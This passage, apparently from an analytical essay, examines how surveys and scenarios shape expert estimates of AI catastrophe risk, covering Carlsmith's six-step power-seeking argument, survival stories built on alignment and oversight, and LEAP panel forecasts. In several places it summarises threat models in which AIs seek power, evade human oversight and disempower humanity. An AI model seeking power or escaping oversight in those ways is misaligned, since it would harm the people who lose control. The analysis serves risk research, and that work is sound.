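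Critics often accuse pessimists of having a motive for their views. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in *Nature* which argued that fear of an all-powerful AI helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. Safety researchers also benefit when the danger seems serious, because their funding depends on it. But AI companies have at least as much to gain if regulators think their products are safe, and engineers may not want to believe that their own work could be catastrophic.

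Someone's motives are a reason to rely less on their word, but they do not show whether an argument is wrong. *Big bang, low bar* objects that *Nature* lacked expertise comparable to that of the scientists it dismissed, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It argues that the possible harm is so large that even a small chance the scientists are right is enough to take them seriously. That is a good reason to investigate the risk, but it does not make a high p(doom) more likely to be accurate.

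Incentives might also affect ratings of particular causes. Someone who works on technical alignment has a reason to consider it the most important problem, and a specialist in regulation has a reason to think the same of weak oversight. These incentives would make experts disagree about causes even if they had the same p(doom), whereas a general impression would raise or lower all of a person's ratings together.

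Superforecasters face a different pressure, because they earn their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years. People who expect little to change often do well on such questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that, on the tournament questions with known answers, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. A forecaster who learns from many questions like these may become too sceptical about rare upheavals.

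The specialists seem to have had the opposite tendency, expecting technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability given to the actual results on four AI benchmarks | 9.7% | 24.6% | All four happened |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
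| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The experts' higher expectations made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The climate results suggest that experts may expect too much of their own fields, so their accuracy about AI may not mean that the pessimists understood the future better. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on these short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

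Forecasters normally correct such habits when they find out they were wrong. A meteorologist who predicts rain too often learns this within weeks, but someone who gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100 may never learn whether 0.1% would have been better. Without that feedback, sceptics and pessimists can both keep a mistaken view for decades, and each group can blame the disagreement on how the other was selected and the incentives it faces.

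## Do detailed scenarios make outcomes seem more likely?

People who disagree about AI often argue by describing a possible future in detail. *AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo and four co-authors in April 2025, follows AI progress almost month by month to two endings, one in which AI kills nearly everyone and one in which the leading American company slows down and people keep control of its AIs. Each added detail makes a story less likely to come true exactly as written, because more things have to happen, but it can make the story seem more likely. People also tend to think an outcome more likely after explaining how it might come about, or when they see its possible causes listed separately.

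### Adding a cause to an outcome

In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman surveyed 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the superpowers would suspend relations. A suspension can happen with or without an invasion, so it must be at least as likely as both events together. But the average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the combination.

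Tversky and Kahneman found smaller gaps for two other outcomes. The averages in the table are geometric means, which stop a few very high answers from dominating.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who answered | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
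| Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

They attribute this to people finding it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred than how likely it is that both will happen. Suppose a forecaster gives an invasion a 1% chance and thinks it would lead to a suspension half the time. The chance of both is then 0.5%. But a forecaster who starts from the 50% may not lower the estimate enough to account for how unlikely the invasion is.

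They tested whether the causal link mattered by asking 115 students about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey. The students chose whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The longer statement cannot be more probable, but 58% chose it. When the longer statement instead mentioned the age of an unrelated Mr G., only 29% of a separate group of 90 people chose it.

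The forecasters' answers can be read more charitably. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. People asked only about a suspension may not have thought of Poland, and people reminded of Poland may have reasonably concluded that the danger was greater than they had assumed. If so, the 0.14% estimate was too low, and the detailed story helped correct it. This does not explain the answers to the heart attack question, because those students saw both statements. Some of them might have read "has had a heart attack" as implying that Mr F. was 55 or younger, but a similar misreading was possible with Mr G., and far fewer people made the error with that version.

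Later results have been mixed. In the best-known version of the problem, people read a description of Linda that suggests she is a feminist, then judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. In 2021 Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated a version of this experiment with 1,032 people. They found the effect for Linda but not for a second character, James, so it depends on the story.

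In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky advises forecasters to be suspicious of the word "and", and to think of other reasons why the superpowers might suspend relations. The second step would help on either reading of the 1982 result, because the estimate would depend less on which cause appeared in the question.

A question about AI could have the same problem if it used the scenario "A company racing a Chinese rival weakens its safety tests, and AI causes a catastrophe by 2050." An expert may find this more convincing than the plain statement that AI causes a catastrophe by 2050. The expert might also rate the race as a very important cause only because it makes the catastrophe easier to picture.

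### Explaining how something could happen

In 1977 Lee Ross and colleagues gave students case histories of psychiatric patients and asked them to explain a later event in a patient's life, such as suicide. Some students believed the event had happened until the researchers told them it was hypothetical. Others knew this from the start. Both groups then judged the event more likely than students who had not explained it.

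John Carroll found in 1978 that merely imagining an outcome could have a similar effect. Shortly before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did.

Derek Koehler reviewed this research in 1991 and argued that the effect comes from temporarily treating a possibility as true. Someone who does this sees the problem in terms of that possibility, interprets ambiguous evidence to fit it, and looks for more evidence that supports it. The extra confidence can remain after they stop treating the possibility as true.

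Imagining an outcome can make it seem more or less likely, depending on how easy it is to picture. In 1985 Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching an invented disease. This made students think they were more likely to catch it if they had read about familiar symptoms, such as headaches and muscle aches, but less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. An expert who tries to picture AI causing human extinction, and cannot think how it would happen, might therefore judge it less likely.

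The effect could still be another explanation for Grace and colleagues' finding that researchers who had thought more about smarter-than-human machines tended to expect worse outcomes. Safety researchers spend much of their time explaining how AI could fail, while many engineers spend theirs working out how it could succeed. However, the students in these experiments knew little about the patients and spent only a short time on the task, whereas people who study a subject for years also find reasons why their explanations are wrong.

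The effect matters more directly when a survey asks about causes before outcomes. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett told researchers to assume that an AI catastrophe had happened. If a survey asked for p(doom) after such a task, the answers might be higher than if it had asked first. Companies use the same kind of exercise in a premortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and explains why.

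Public debate may have a similar influence on a larger scale. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) argue in *Facts vs. Fears* that discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem riskier, whatever the evidence shows, because discussion makes the hazard easier to remember and imagine. They describe how scientists working on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) drew attention to the remote risk of contamination and soon regretted it. People at first praised them for being responsible, but later, according to one account, "the scarier the scenario, the wider the publicity it received". Such publicity could make people too worried about AI, but it isn't evidence for or against the warnings scientists give.

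### Splitting an outcome into parts

A fault tree is a diagram engineers use to show how a system could fail, with a branch for each group of causes. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when branches are missing. They gave students a fault tree for a car that won't start and asked how many of every 100 failures came from each branch. The full tree had six named branches and one for all other problems. Some students received a shorter version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief (such as vandalism). Slovic and colleagues also report the answers of professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience.

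| Cause of failure | Students, full tree | Students, short tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, short tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 41.0% | 48.3% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 9.6% | 22.9% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 10.8% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 24.8% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 2.5% | – |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 21.5% |

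On the full tree, the students assigned 39 percentage points to the three branches missing from the short tree. On the short tree, all 39 points should have gone to "all other problems", raising it from 7.8% to 46.8%. It rose to only 14%, and the students gave most of the missing points to the branches they could still see. In a second experiment, people who saw a short tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason.

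Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students, but the mechanics moved 41% of the missing points (15.5 of 38.1) to "all other problems", while the students moved 16%. The difference could partly be chance, because only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 saw the short one. However, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports a similar result from another fault-tree experiment, in which people who knew more about the subject also adjusted too little but were less biased than people who knew less.

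Forgetting may not explain the whole effect. People might reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree included the most important branches. They may also assign a fault to a different branch, as Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988. For example, someone who sees no branch for the starting system could count a bad connection to the starter as a battery problem, which would change their answers without any change in their beliefs about cars.

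Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (reprinted 2012) also reports that when a branch was split in two, people gave more importance to the two parts together than to the single branch. Adding detail to a branch without splitting it made little difference.

Listing the separate ways an event could happen is called unpacking. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler tried to explain its effects in *Support Theory* (1994). On their account, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If s(A) is the support for one possibility and s(B) the support for its alternative, then

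P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

People usually think of less evidence for a general description of an outcome than for its parts when they see the parts separately. Describing an outcome in parts therefore tends to raise its judged probability, and describing the alternative in parts tends to lower the outcome's probability. In one experiment, students estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, but separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

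Suppose an AI expert's support for "catastrophe" is 1 and for "no catastrophe" is 4. The expert then judges the probability of catastrophe to be 1/5, or 20%. Now suppose a survey asks separately about loss of control, misuse and war, which have support of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The total support for catastrophe is now 1.8, while support for "no catastrophe" is still 4, so the judged probability of catastrophe rises to 1.8/5.8, or about 31%.

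| What the survey unpacks | Support for catastrophe | Support for no catastrophe | Judged probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Catastrophe | 1.8 | 4 | 31% |
| No catastrophe | 1 | 7 | 12.5% |
| Both | 1.8 | 7 | 20.5% |

The probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe add up to 100% in every row, so checking an expert's answers for contradictions would not reveal the effect. In this example, unpacking both sides brings the estimate close to its starting value only because of the numbers chosen. A longer or more persuasive list on one side would still shift the estimate.

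Unpacking an outcome into examples can also make it seem less likely. Steven Sloman and colleagues found in 2004 that people thought death from disease less likely when the question gave examples such as pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis, which cause relatively few deaths, even though it added "or any other disease". A survey that illustrates AI catastrophe with far-fetched examples could make catastrophe seem less likely.

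The way Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey divided causes could have affected researchers' answers. If the survey had combined its three scenarios about misaligned AI, researchers might have given the combination a lower probability than they gave the three in total. Similarly, "weak oversight" might seem more important overall if a survey divided it into weak regulation by governments and weak supervision inside companies.

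### Do scenarios make planners more confident?

In scenario planning, people describe several different futures and then consider how well a decision would work in each. The oil company Shell made the method famous after responding well to the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973. Supporters often recommend scenario planning as a cure for overconfidence, since people who have thought about several futures should be less sure of any one.

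Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues found only two earlier experiments on how scenarios affect confidence, with opposite results (*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, 2014). Paul Schoemaker (1993) asked MBA students to forecast figures such as profit margins for a business issue of their choice. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges around their forecasts, which suggests they had become less certain. Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek (1996) asked psychology undergraduates for long-term forecasts of things like the world population and Chicago's murder rate. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than those who had read none.

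Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the studies' results may differ because Schoemaker's students knew more about their subjects, or because Schoemaker had no control group. Without a control group, his study can't rule out that the students widened their ranges just because they were answering for a second time.

They then studied three workshops in which transport executives, government planners and other experts assessed investments in American freight transport over the next 30 years. In two of the workshops, the experts first said whether a planning agency should make each investment and how sure they were. They spent the morning discussing one randomly assigned scenario, answered again, and then answered a third time after hearing about the other scenarios.

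At a workshop run by an American port, the experts' average confidence was 81.1% before they saw any scenarios and 81.4% at the end, although 70% of their individual judgements had changed. Overall confidence also did not change significantly in a workshop at a state transport department.

The single scenarios had clearer effects. When experts at the port changed their judgement of an investment, 63% of the changes were in its favour if their group considered it useful in the group's scenario, compared with 31% if the group considered it wasteful. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed their judgement 37% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Part of this gap arises because someone who is already certain cannot become more confident.

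The scenarios alone may not have caused these shifts. Before answering the second questionnaire, the experts had discussed each investment with colleagues and voted on it openly, so some may have followed the group or wanted to be consistent with their vote. No comparison group discussed the investments without a scenario. The experts also judged the investments rather than the scenarios, so it is unclear whether they came to see their assigned future as more likely.

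The third workshop, at a federal agency, suggests that looking at several scenarios can change people's decisions. The share of recommendations for the least flexible kind of investment fell from 65% to 50%. Legislators who read several AI scenarios might likewise prefer rules that they can revise later, even if their p(doom) stays the same.

### Many ways to fail, or many ways to survive

Writers on AI risk unpack both the reasons to expect a catastrophe and the reasons not to, but rarely in the same place. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists reasons to expect one, including that people will build very capable AIs with goals that conflict with human welfare. *Taxonomy of AI risk counterarguments* lists positions that would each be enough to remove the worry. Support theory predicts that if two people with the same opinion each read a different list, the one who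 read *Ten arguments* would end up with the higher p(doom).

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne deliberately start from survival and describe four ways it could happen. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful, and in a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. If extremely powerful AI does arrive, humanity may survive through alignment, where the AI's goals keep it from destroying people, or through oversight, where people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

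Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so Cappelen and colleagues multiply the chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the previous stories have failed. A person who gives every story a 50% chance of success on that assumption has a p(doom) of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The table gives Cappelen and colleagues' examples.

| Chance that the story succeeds | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
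|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

Small disagreements about each story compound quickly. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly write that the strong optimist thinks survival 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. That figure is the ratio of the pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction to the optimist's. The optimist puts the chance of survival at 99.99%, about three times the pessimist's 34%.

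These values of p(doom) also depend on how many survival stories the list includes. A person who gives 50% to any story they can't rule out would arrive at 25% with two stories, 6.25% with four and 1.6% with six. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that the list could include an entry for "other survival stories", which at 50% would halve the moderate optimist's p(doom) to about 3%. They discuss some possibilities, including repeated good luck, people merging with AI, and hostile AIs that keep one another in check, but treat them mostly as special cases of alignment or oversight.

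Unpacking survival into separate stories should make it seem more likely, but the paper might have the opposite effect on readers because it explains at length why each story could fail. If Koehler is right about explanation, readers who work through those reasons may find every story less plausible. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is stronger.

*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) points out that people usually assume humanity will survive and then ask what might go wrong. The paper aims to make optimists explain how humanity will survive, instead of only criticising arguments for danger. Either starting point can help reveal hidden assumptions, but neither is evidence about which outcome is more likely.

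Cappelen and colleagues conclude that a p(doom) of at least 5% is hard to avoid. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity, alignment and oversight together must succeed at least 75% of the time to keep the risk at or below 5% (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05). The arithmetic is right, but the 80% limit is a judgement that some sceptics would reject. The 5% also isn't comparable with most survey answers, because it covers a few thousand years and includes futures in which people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices. In a response to critics, Cappelen and colleagues rely on this long period to argue that even countries could cause extinction-level disasters.

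### Multiplying the steps

Breaking a story into steps should protect people from being impressed by its details. If a catastrophe requires six things to happen, and each has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, its probability is

0.8⁶ = 26%.

Many people would probably guess a higher number, because every step is likely. But the method has the opposite danger. If each step really has a 90% chance, the answer is

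0.9⁶ = 53%.

An expert who is slightly too cautious at every step would therefore halve the final estimate.

The best-known calculation of this kind for AI is in a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming that the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
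|---|---|
| People can affordably build AIs that are highly capable, make plans and understand strategy | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build AIs that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build AIs that do but still seem attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these AIs seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
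| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| All six | 5% |

Carlsmith later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. Moderate changes to the individual steps could produce an increase of this size, since adding ten percentage points to each of the first five would raise the result from 5% to 12%.

The calculation has the same structure as the one by Cappelen and colleagues, because each step that fails to happen is a way for humanity to survive. Carlsmith presents the steps as an argument for danger, so sceptics only have to find the weakest one, whereas readers of the survival stories have to defend at least one route to survival. The same person might give different probabilities to the two sets of questions without noticing that they were much the same.

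Alex Lawsen objects that AI could lead to catastrophe by several routes, some of which don't fit a single chain of steps. If Carlsmith's route had a 5% chance and two independent routes had the same chance, the total would be

1 − 0.95³ = 14%.

Carlsmith's estimate was meant to cover only AIs that seek power, so it was reasonable to leave out misuse, but it would be a mistake to treat the 5% as the total danger from AI. It is harder to account for a catastrophe in which AIs do take power but one of the six steps never happens in the form described.

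People may also fail to update their estimates for later steps to reflect the assumption that earlier steps have happened. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president. Giving each stage a 50% chance produced an overall probability of about 2%. Trump won the nomination the following year. The figures for the later stages look too low, because a candidate who has already survived four stages has probably shown unusual strength, though one unlikely success does not prove that the forecast was wrong. Likewise, if AIs have already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, that is evidence about how well people can control them.

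Writing the steps down still has an advantage over a single guess, because critics can see which number they reject. It also helps reveal inconsistencies. If the probabilities an expert gives for each step multiply to 5%, but their immediate estimate of the overall probability is 30%, at least one of the two needs correcting. The expert may have been swayed by a good story, set the probabilities of several steps too low, or left out other routes to catastrophe.

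### What forecasts for slow and rapid progress can show

The LEAP panel uses scenarios in a simpler way. In its ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panelists estimated how likely an AI-related catastrophe would be after either slow or rapid AI progress by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians for the experts.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Rapid as a multiple of slow |
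|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

Conditional forecasts avoid part of the problem that Tversky and Kahneman found. People seem to find it natural to judge how likely an effect is if its cause occurs, and a conditional forecast requires that judgement. The panel can ask separately how likely rapid progress is.

This makes it easier to see why experts disagree. Suppose two experts both accept the 2050 figures of 1% for slow progress and 5% for rapid progress, and think progress must be one or the other. If one gives rapid progress an 80% chance and the other gives it 10%, their overall estimates are 4.2% and 1.4%. This threefold difference in p(doom) comes entirely from their disagreement about speed, so arguing about oversight or misuse would not resolve it.

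The two sets of forecasts can also be checked against each other for consistency. The experts' overall medians were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. If progress could only be slow or rapid, these medians would imply a 24%, 25% and 38% chance of rapid progress, respectively. The three numbers should be the same, because all the scenarios describe AI in 2030. Futures between slow and rapid progress could explain the difference, as could the use of medians.

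Short scenarios also leave out relevant details, as the question about shutting down an AI did in the adversarial collaboration. The Forecasting Research Institute found that both optimists and pessimists thought rapid progress would be more dangerous because society would have less time to adapt. But some experts expected smaller disasters to lead to protective measures before anything killed 10% of humanity, and the scenario did not specify whether smaller disasters would come first. Adding such details would make the scenario less likely, so the forecasts would apply to fewer possible futures.

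Describing rapid progress might also make its dangers easier to imagine, and so raise the forecasts that depend on it. The medians can't rule this out, but experts' forecasts worsened much more for some outcomes than for others under rapid progress. They expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to be 52% higher than under slow progress, and the risk of catastrophe by 2050 to be five times as high. They also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

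These questions were all about harm, but the next survey, from 16 June to 7 July 2026, was about benefits. Its results are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*.

| Expert median | Recent figure | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 0.5 million |
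| Life expectancy in the United States in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

The experts also expected economic growth in advanced economies to reach 5% a year in 2050 if AI advances rapidly, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. But they expected life satisfaction worldwide to hardly rise, however fast AI advances. Some pointed out that it had barely changed during the 2008 financial crisis or the COVID-19 pandemic.

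Experts saw rapid progress as both more dangerous and more beneficial, which is the opposite of what the affect heuristic would predict. However, this comparison is between scenarios, so it does not show whether the experts most worried about catastrophe also expected the smallest benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute could find out by comparing the answers of people who took both surveys.

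Even then, some links would be reasonable. Someone who thinks AI may kill much of humanity before 2100 has reason to expect a lower life expectancy in that year. A better test is the survey's question about how much American chatbot users would need to be paid to give up AI for a month. The median forecast was about $450 for 2026, and $1,500 for 2030 if progress is rapid. Fear of a catastrophe later in the century gives little reason to think chatbots will be less useful in 2030, so if pessimists gave lower figures for the same scenario, a general impression of AI would be a more plausible explanation.

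## How much do wording, answer format and setting change experts' answers?

Detailed scenarios can change people's answers by giving them something new to think about, but answers can also change when only the form of the question changes. The largest known change of this kind for AI risk comes from a survey of the public. Changes in AI experts' answers have been smaller, mostly affecting the dates they give for future AI abilities. Nobody seems to have repeated the public experiment with experts.

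### Percentages and odds

Alongside its 2022 tournament on existential risk, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction.

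| Extinction by 2100 | Public, percentage | Public, odds | Percentage answer as a multiple | Tournament experts, percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 | 6% |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 | 3% |

This may be anchoring, in which a number that people happen to see pulls their answers towards it. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked what share of United Nations countries were African. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

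The extinction surveys may anchor experts' answers both upward and downward. Asking for a percentage brings to mind numbers between 1 and 99, while examples such as lightning suggest odds of 1 in X with a very large X. The institute changed the format and added examples at the same time, so we can't tell from the results which mattered more. It could find out by giving the same examples as percentages, or by asking for odds but using examples of more common events, such as rolling a five with a die.

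AI Impacts points out that even if the effect is real and widespread, the lower answers people give as odds might not be more reliable than their percentages. The format also did not greatly change how people compared causes. AI accounted for 40% of the median extinction risk in the first survey and 50% in the second, although the medians for AI and for extinction overall had both fallen by a factor of more than half a million.

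Experts may be less easily swayed, because many have a p(doom) in mind before anyone asks. But even a much weaker effect would matter. The median answer from the tournament's AI experts was 3%. If asking for odds divided that by a thousand, it would be about 1 in 33,000.

AI Impacts doubts that the 5% median in its survey of researchers came from rounding up a tiny probability. Someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, which is even harder to explain by rounding. The argument is good if respondents already had a tiny number in mind, but weaker if they had no number, because the percentage format could then have helped produce the 5%.

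### Tasks, occupations and dates

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked 774 when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. In all three surveys it was more than 60 years later.

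| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

The wording made much less difference to forecasts of early arrival. In 2023, the researchers gave a 10% chance of arrival by 2027 when asked about tasks and by 2037 when asked about occupations.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what explains the gap, and note that the two questions differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have thought of occupations as involving more physical work or, despite the instructions, have taken "automation" to mean that employers actually replace people.

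The assumption that science continues without major disruption probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Suppose the chance of automating every occupation by 2116 is 80% if there is no major disruption and zero if there is one. For the overall chance to be 50%, the probability of a disruption would have to be 37.5%, since 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. Few of the researchers seem likely to have thought a disruption was that probable.

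The order of the questions may have mattered more. Before giving a date for all occupations, researchers estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last machines could replace. Someone who has just thought of a job that is especially hard to automate may well give a later date for all occupations. This resembles unpacking, except that it draws attention to obstacles.

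Another comparison in the same survey is easier to interpret, because only the answer format changed. Half the researchers estimated the probability of reaching a milestone within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The others estimated the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second group's put it 17 years away. The researchers received their formats at random, so this is good evidence that the format changes experts' answers.

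Rewording a question does not always change experts' answers. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave half of them an extra example about biased AI systems. The example made no difference to the answers.

### Naming a cause of extinction

The questions about extinction-like outcomes also differed in whether they named a cause. The first three questions in the table went to separate groups, while everyone received the fourth.

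| What the researchers judged | Answers | Median | Share who gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Machines that can do every task have an extremely bad long-run impact, assuming they exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

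The researchers' median probability of extinction from losing control of AI was twice their median for extinction from AI advances in general. It should not have been higher, because losing control of AI is one way in which AI advances could cause extinction. Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern when they added a Soviet invasion of Poland to a question about diplomatic relations. Naming a cause may have made extinction easier for the researchers to imagine.

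The doubled median makes the effect look larger than it was. Many researchers gave round numbers such as 5% or 10%, and the median jumps from one to the other when the share giving at least 10% passes one half. That share differed between the two groups by only four percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.4 points, so chance could plausibly account for the difference. However, the version about losing control also had a 10% median in 2022, compared with 5% for the more general one.

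### Was the slowest scenario too fast?

The LEAP panel's first survey, in the summer of 2025, asked about three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and independently develops cures for cancer. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. It can also book a family holiday and write decent short stories, but its novels need heavy rewriting. Some homes have robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher, but more slowly than most people can.

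Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as "best matching" the general level of AI progress. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario. They were instructed to consider what AI could do cheaply and reliably, whether or not people were using it.

Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario required a great deal of progress and that there was no option for less. Bouchard thought this scenario described AI at or near the level of general intelligence. Panelists might have treated it as the least that could reasonably happen, and so expected more progress than they otherwise would have.

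Connacher Murphy, one of the panel report's authors, replied that anyone who expected less progress could still choose the slow scenario as the best match. Murphy also said the question was not designed to capture the extremes, and that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse. Some panelists had the opposite complaint and thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025.

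Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a large grant to the institute, added that the answers did not suggest most panelists thought the slow scenario would be hard to reach. Bouchard replied that measuring the effect of a question's wording requires more than one version of the question, just as measuring a drug's effect requires a control group.

Bouchard is right about this. With the "best matching" wording, respondents who expect stagnation know which scenario to choose, but the list can still influence what they expect. The institute could test this by adding a fourth scenario, in which AI hardly improves, to the list shown to a random half of the panel. If the original list had no influence, the slow and stagnation scenarios together would still receive about 28% in that half. The experiments on fault trees suggest their combined share would be higher.

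A different question provides some indirect evidence. The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on the ten-level Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Experts could choose a much lower level, but the Forecasting Research Institute reports that among those who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average expectation in 2025 was 7.86. They apparently expected AI to matter a lot. But a large impact by 2040 is compatible with slow progress until 2030.

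AI's progress since the survey has weakened the claim that the slow scenario was extremely demanding. By METR's measure, AI could complete software tasks of just over three hours with 80% success in May 2026. The scenario required success on only about half of eight-hour jobs, so AI had probably met or come close to that standard more than four years early.

Robots are a better example for Bouchard, who pointed out in December 2025 that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect robots capable of such household chores until mid-2032. The software abilities in the slow scenario therefore seem little beyond what AI achieved within about a year, but the robotic abilities may be beyond what robots will achieve by 2030. The scenario also falls well short of the institute's definition of artificial general intelligence, because an AI that cannot handle about half of eight-hour software jobs does not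 outperform skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work.

The scenario may still have influenced the answers. But if it led panelists to expect more progress, it may have made their answers more accurate.

People in the dispute also read the same description differently. Bouchard thought the slow scenario was close to general intelligence, while some panelists thought it described the present. Two panelists who agree about how fast AI will improve could therefore choose different scenarios because they disagree about what it can already do. Murphy said that the researchers had tried versions with a section on current abilities, but that extra questions tire respondents.

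### Reading a vote share as a probability

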